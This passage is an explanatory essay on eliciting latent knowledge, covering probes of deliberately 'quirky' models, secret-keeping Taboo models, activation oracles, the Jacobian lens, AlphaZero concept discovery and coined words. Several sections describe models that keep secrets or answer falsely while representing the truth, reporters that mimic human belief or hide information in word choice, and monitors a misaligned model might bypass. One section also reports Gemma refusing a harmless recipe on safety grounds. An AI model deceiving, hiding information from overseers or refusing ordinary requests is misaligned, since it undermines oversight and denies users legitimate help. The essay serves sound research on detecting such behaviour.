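Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that other features satisfy this condition just as well as truth does. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe has zero loss if it gives the question's two answers probabilities of 1 and 0 when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent. A probe for what a viewer would believe about the diamond also has zero loss, since a viewer who thinks the diamond is in the room also denies that it is gone. The condition therefore doesn't favour a translator over a simulator. It also doesn't determine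 which end of the probe's scale means "true", so researchers still need a few labels.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this probe and several others on models they had deliberately made unreliable. They trained each model further to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model learned to answer "yes" for Bob whenever the city was east of Greenwich, which is right for Tokyo but makes it wrong about New York and Sydney. They produced 96 of these "quirky" models from 12 sets of questions and eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters.

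The correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same in Alice's prompts but differ in Bob's, so a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to find either one. In the most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tried them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

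They compared the results with two reference probes. One had learned Bob's wrong answers from Bob's prompts and scored 0.53. The other had learned correct answers from Alice's prompts and scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best probe that had seen only Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, so the share of the gap it recovered was

(0.79 − 0.53) ÷ (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues give the figure as 75%. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

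Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the truth on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best probe on familiar prompts. This rule doesn't require labels for Bob's prompts, and nobody would have those labels in practice.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though its supposed advantage was learning from unlabelled data. It was also sensitive to wording. On one model, Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single question format and none of it with a mixture of formats, while an ordinary probe trained on labels improved from 63% to 70%.

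The experiment is good evidence that a network can keep representing the truth while it outputs something else. But it doesn't distinguish a translator from a human simulator. The correct labels are facts that well-informed people know, so a probe for what such people believe would also have passed. A weighted sum is too simple to work out those beliefs from scratch, but it could read them from a network that already represents them.

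The labels also determine which variable a probe finds. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's wrong answers and applied them to Alice's prompts, the probes did not switch to the correct answers the model was now giving. The network apparently represented Bob's rule in both kinds of prompt, and the probes had found it.

Quirky models have since become a benchmark for newer methods, such as the one in *MechELK* (2026). Other researchers use models that keep a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, but they recovered it both by prompting the model and by inspecting its activations.

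Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned 20 models of this kind, each with one of five secret words. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when the model was answering an unrelated question. But they warn that activations from the same 20 models appeared in both the training and test data. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise each model and match it to its word, without reading the word from the activations.

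### Asking another model

Each probe answers only one question. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced LatentQA, in which a language model receives activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such translators on a wider range of tasks. Their activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target, the model it examines.

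A prompt for the oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks holds the place of one recorded activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each recorded vector v to the oracle's own activations h at that position:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The vertical bars stand for length. If h has a length of 10 and v a length of 50, the program shrinks v to a fifth of its length before adding it. This scaling lets the oracle take vectors from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations.

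Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions the target had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. The rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. Examples of this last kind can be made from any text, because the text itself contains the answers.

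Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models, although the training had used activations only from the original models. The oracle named the secret word of Taboo models 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting activations. When the target had received its secret instructions in encoded form, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that use only prompting, such as getting the target to complete the sentence "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues caution that an oracle often answers with little basis, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

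### Guessing from the text

Activations contain much information about the text that produced them. A translator may therefore recover the text and answer from its own knowledge, much as a human simulator would, ignoring whatever else the target network has computed.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this possibility on factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country has. An ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B, given the original text and no activations, answered 64% correctly, the same as a LatentQA translator with access to the activations. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and an ordinary model that saw only the reconstruction averaged 64% too. A translator's score on these questions therefore can't show that it reads anything from the activations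 beyond the text.

A better test gives the target and the translator different knowledge. Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, drinks and games, and trained the target, the translator or both on these facts. They gave the target a person's name and asked the translator about that person. The table shows the translator's average score over six kinds of fact.

| Who had learned the facts | Translator's average score |
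|---|---|
| Target only | 0% |
| Both | 24% |
| Translator only | 27% |

When only the translator had learned the facts, a faithful translator should have reported that the target had not. Instead, it answered about as accurately as when the target had learned them. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values in its training data. The facts may also have been hard to read from the target's activations, since a simple probe averaged only 25%. But the last row is difficult to explain unless the translator used its own knowledge.

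In another version, Li and colleagues shuffled real attributes that suited the people's names, then trained the target on the shuffled facts. The translator's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so the answers seem to have been guesses based on the names.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with shuffled facts. Oracles based on open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and one based on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Most of the oracles' answers were wrong, but the facts were in neither the prompt nor the oracles' training data, so the improvement over the untrained copy suggests that the oracles were getting some information from the activations.

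### Better training and a new blind spot

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) designed training questions that are harder to answer from the text alone. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a record of the target's reasoning in two and write a question about the later part that was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this change and several smaller ones, the chance-adjusted score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

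They also found that evaluations can underestimate an oracle. On a yes-or-no task about whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 50%. But its AUROC was 0.83, because it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. On a question about why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given one activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than that of an ordinary copy of the model given the full text, which suggests that activations can provide information beyond the text.

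Even the improved oracles often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question repeatedly. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Repetition helps with random errors but wouldn't expose a translator that makes the same guess from the text every time.

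Bauer and colleagues expect more from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026. The translator describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Rewarding the translator for accurate rebuilding encourages it to describe what the activation contains. But ARC's contest showed that a reporter rewarded this way can hide information in its choice of words.

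Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations made it worse at reading that model. With Taboo models that gave hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. With models that refused to discuss their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

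The word could still be read from the activations of the oracle that failed to report it. The oracle may have learned to disregard the word because a concept present in every training example doesn't help distinguish one answer from another. In the SmartVault, a reporter might similarly fail to mention a camera flaw that was present throughout training.

### The part of a model that can be put into words

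Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a way to read words from activations without training a translator. They calculated how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They averaged the results over many positions and a thousand prompts, which gave a matrix J for each layer. The model already has a matrix W that turns its final activations into a score for every token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for an activation vector h are

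scores = W × J × h

A high score for "spider" means that activations like these tend to make the model say "spider" at some point, even if it doesn't in this text. The averaging is meant to separate this general tendency from the effect of one particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such effects.

The lens gives each token its own direction in the activations. It works well from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output. In those layers, typically only about 25 of these directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such directions can account for. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

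They tested the lens by intervention, mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention spiders, but "spider" scores highly in the middle layers. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step, swaps like this produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time.

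Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. They found a direction for each unspoken concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it produced the expected new answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The outside part's success rate fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space contents fixed.

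These results are better evidence of translation than a correct answer alone. A tool could guess "spider" from the prompt, but the guess wouldn't give researchers a direction that changes the model's conclusion in the expected way.

The J-space leaves out much of what the model does. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right length although no numbers appeared in the J-space. Numbers appeared there only when the model had to report or reason about the line's length.

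Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position also left the model able to classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but the strongest version of this intervention reduced its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step almost to zero. What a model can report may therefore differ from what it uses for routine prediction, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a mistaken account of how it adds. If a SmartVault predictor forecast tampered footage by a similar routine, the tampering might never appear in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misaligned model, partly because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space.

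### When nobody knows the answer

In all these tests, the experimenters could judge the result because they already knew the answer in human terms. Mallen and colleagues knew where the cities were, Li and colleagues had invented the people, and Gurnee and colleagues knew how many legs an ant has. Mallen and colleagues explain that experimenting on questions that human experts can't answer isn't practical, because there would be no correct answers to measure progress against. They instead used questions that were hard for language models or concerned less familiar facts, but even the hardest were about things people have words for, such as cities, sums and book reviews.

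A test of this kind can show that a translator finds a familiar variable in a new situation, but not what it would do with a variable that has no human counterpart. An activation oracle would still answer in ordinary language, perhaps with the nearest familiar concept, and nobody would have a correct answer to check it against.

The Jacobian lens doesn't depend on labels, but its basic version can only name concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related. If it listed "diamond", "screen" and "camera", the vault's owners wouldn't know whether the screen was blocking the camera or leaning against a wall.

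At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret the highest-scoring words. They don't know whether these words are noise, fragments of concepts that have no single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise.

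## What can be done when the AI has a concept that people lack?

If some of the words that Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret stand for real concepts, no mapping onto the existing human nodes can express those concepts. People can either leave such a concept out or add a node for it to their own model. In the example of the vault that is sometimes open, a person who added a node for whether it was open could use a different theft probability for each case.

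Narrow elicitation leaves out concepts that people lack. It is enough for asking whether the diamond is still there, but it doesn't let people use the AI's concepts to judge a plan before it runs. Adding a node was easy in the vault example because "open" is an ordinary word. Learning a concept that nobody has named is harder, and the most direct attempt so far comes from chess.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

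AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations of the game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network, although the network was not trained on human games.

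Human concepts may not cover everything a strong network represents. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store familiar concepts in another form, as Othello-GPT did with the colours of the discs.

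Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people lack. They assumed that a concept is a direction v in the activations of one layer, and that AlphaZero often prefers one line of play to another because the concept is more present in it. For every step t of the two lines, they required

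v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

where z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ for those in an inferior line. (When AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the vectors that meet these conditions, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which pushes most entries to zero. A vector of zeros meets the conditions as written, so a working version also has to demand some minimum gap.

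Suppose a layer has three units, and the minimum gap is 1. Subtracting the inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (1, 1, 0) after one move and (−2, 1, 1) after the next. The smallest vector that works is (0, 1, 0), because only the second unit is higher in the preferred line both times. The layers that Schut and colleagues studied have 16,384 units. They chose these layers because positions from AlphaZero's games vary in more independent directions there than positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 compared with 7,857 in one layer).

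This search produces many vectors, and some describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First, they checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on the best move in less than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. About 1.7% of the original candidates passed both filters.

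The novelty filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but this doesn't prove that people lack the concept, since a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely arises in play. The first filter also limits the conclusions, because it selected for concepts that are easy to teach. Some of the discarded vectors were probably noise, but others may have represented knowledge that is hard to teach.

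### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not describe the concepts in words or tell the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

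| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. On White's ninth move, a grandmaster placed a bishop on the square e3, a natural way to develop the piece. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed, although the detour seems at first to achieve nothing. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. After this exchange, White is better if the pawn is on h6 but has a losing position otherwise. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four after the lesson.

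All four grandmasters improved, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for the average gain, which seems too small, because 13 changes with this pattern and this average have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is encouraging but far from conclusive with four people.

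The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so we can't tell whether the participants learned particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level do that anyway. They did include this control for their AI students. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions, even when the test used random positions. So at least part of what the AI students gained was general skill, and the same could be true of the grandmasters.

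It is also unclear what the grandmasters added to their own models. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what their two examples have in common. A person can learn to choose AlphaZero's moves without being able to say when the concept is present. That may be enough in chess, where a player can test an idea by playing it out, but the SmartVault's owners can't safely test a plan by carrying it out.

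### Coining a word for it

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people need new words for machine concepts. If researchers find something in a network that resembles sentiment and call it "sentiment", they are likely to assume that it matches the human idea. With a new word, they can more easily remember that it may not match. The AlphaZero study, which Kim also worked on, used puzzles to avoid the need for new words.

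One objection is that a long enough description in existing words would work. The three researchers agree that it might, but reply that people couldn't easily combine such descriptions the way they combine "house" with other words to make "houseboat" and "courthouse". Another objection is that the gap between human and AI concepts will close by itself as models grow. The researchers predict that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen it, but the mixed evidence on whether networks converge doesn't settle the question.

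To create a word, they add a token to a language model and give it a new embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. They put the token in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer" and adjust only its embedding until the model tends to give the responses they want. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

Two of their three tests used new words to convey human concepts to the machine, one for the length of responses and one for their variety. For example, when they asked Google's Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. With the new word for variety in the prompt, the guesses varied much more.

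The third test is the relevant one here because it tried to capture Gemma's own idea of a good response in a word. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scores. Gemma then gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to responses that were supposed to be extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 to those that were supposed to be extremely not good. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The responses Gemma scored lowest were often refusals, so the word revealed something about its standard. But the difference in scores is small, and these figures don't show whether the ordinary word "good" would have worked as well.

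In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, on a small version of Gemma. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples, although the word for long answers closed only 36%.

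They also tried a new word for something closer to a machine concept, namely responses to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead.

Gemma could also describe the new words, although its training had included no descriptions. To check a description, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions, closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

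Some results show how a description can work on a machine and still mislead a person. The researchers had trained one word on single-sentence answers, and Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms. When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini's fell from 37 to 4. An English speaker wouldn't guess that "lack" means "brief". The longer description of the word for wrong answers specified a confused or unhelpful tone, random words and spelling mistakes. It closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself, but a reader would picture gibberish rather than an ordinary false answer.

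So people can use a word without understanding the concept, as the paper that proposed the idea concedes. It says people can understand a new concept only if it lies just beyond what they already know. In terms of Bayesian networks, a new word gives people the name of a node but not its parents or its probabilities. They can ask for more or less of the concept, but they can't infer anything from its presence. A better test would be whether people who have learned a word can predict what the model will do when the word appears in a new prompt.

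### Science with AI assistants

Chess puzzles and new words teach people one concept at a time. In their report on the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues considered two ways to expand a person's whole model of the world. In the first, AI assistants help people do science, defined broadly to include everything from reading a book to running an experiment. Developers would train the assistants only on tasks that can be broken down repeatedly until the parts are small enough for a person to check directly.

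The counterexample is that gradient descent may find the same knowledge with much less computation. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that this is always so. Someone could answer them by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, about as efficiently, but nobody has shown this. Chess is a small example of their worry. If AlphaZero's plans are as new as the novelty filter suggests, self-play found plans that people had missed in centuries of study, and explaining them was a separate project that has only partly succeeded.

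### Adopting the model that predicts best

The second proposal, imitative generalization, lets gradient descent choose the changes to the human's model. A program considers possible changes, learns how people with AI assistants would make predictions after adopting each one, and searches for the change that leads to the best predictions. It also penalises changes that people find improbable. If Z is a change, the search maximises

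log P(observations | people adopt Z) + log P(Z)

where people assess the second probability. The hope is that the winning change will add, say, an account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were, so that people can still answer questions about them.

The penalty may not protect these nodes. Suppose one change adds transistors and keeps the diamond, and people give it a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is a penalty of 10 bits. Another change replaces every familiar node, and people find it so implausible that its penalty is 1,000 bits. If the model with the second change predicts each frame of video 0.01 bits better, it makes up the 990-bit difference after 99,000 frames, or about 69 minutes of footage at 24 frames per second.

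People would then have a model that predicts video very well, but they could use it to label only the video itself. One could instead restrict gradient descent to narrow subjects, such as how transistors behave, and leave the rest of the human model unchanged. Christiano and colleagues mention this approach but set it aside because they want a method that still works if broad, incomprehensible models turn out to be the most useful.

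### Would people recognise the right match?

Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might still come to understand such a concept, because making sense of a model may be much easier than finding it. They imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the program and a way to watch the result as video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules themselves, but once they had the program, they might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to everyday things. The true correspondence might "click into place" once they found it.

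The AlphaZero study offers some support for this. After 50 passes through a small set of well-chosen positions, the AI students reached a level on a concept that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play. Learning from a teacher evidently took far less training than discovery. But each student was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same architecture and much the same variables, so this is weak evidence about students with a different ontology. The grandmasters did have a different ontology, and they still missed about half of the puzzles after their lessons.

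The hope lacks an account of how people would know that a correspondence is correct. Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that would work for any model, at least if people had unlimited time to carry it out. Developers could then train a reporter to give the answers that the procedure would lead to. Without such a procedure, they would have to reward reporters whose answers seem right, which could again produce a human simulator, this time using the enlarged human model.

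The feeling that everything fits does not show that a match is correct. In the example of the vault with two locks, "right lock shut" and "locks in the same position" matched in every probability, and the match was still wrong. The alien program is also a favourable case, because its video shows the world people live in, so they can check a proposed match against anything they see.

### Agreeing on the things and learning the processes

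All these proposals treat one model as given and try to bring the other closer to it. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) rejects this framing. It draws on the philosophers Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Hubert Dreyfus to argue that people and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own position. On this view, the task is to build common ground between the two, so that an AI's reasoning stays answerable to what people care about.

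The proposed meeting point relies on a distinction from DOLCE, a formal scheme for classifying what exists. Endurants are things that persist through time and are wholly present at each moment, such as a diamond or a person. Perdurants are processes and events that unfold over time, such as a theft. People would decide which endurants there are, and the AI would infer the perdurants that involve them. The paper justifies this division on the grounds that people are the ones who are accountable for the outcome and have a stake in the situation, not that machines are unable to identify things.

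In the SmartVault, the owners would require the AI to report what happens to a diamond, a pedestal, a camera and a thief. The AI could not drop "diamond" just because another variable predicts better, which is how imitative generalization can fail. The AlphaZero study already works this way, since AlphaZero and the grandmasters share the pieces and the board, and each concept is a plan for moving the pieces. This may be partly why the grandmasters could learn from examples alone.

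The division makes clear who decides what the description has to include, which the other proposals leave open, but it doesn't solve the problem of translation. When the AI reports that nobody has moved the diamond, someone still has to check that the report reflects what the predictor represents rather than what a viewer would believe. A predictor trained only on footage may not separate things from processes. Forcing it to do so could distort its model, as in the Arbital page's example of an agent that could think only in classical atoms and invented an outer universe to hold them.

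The division also fits some discoveries badly. People who explain illness by bad air need the concept of a new thing, the virus, not just a new process involving things they already recognise. If only people may add things to the shared description, an AI that has discovered the virus must first persuade them that it exists, which still requires them to learn a concept they lack.
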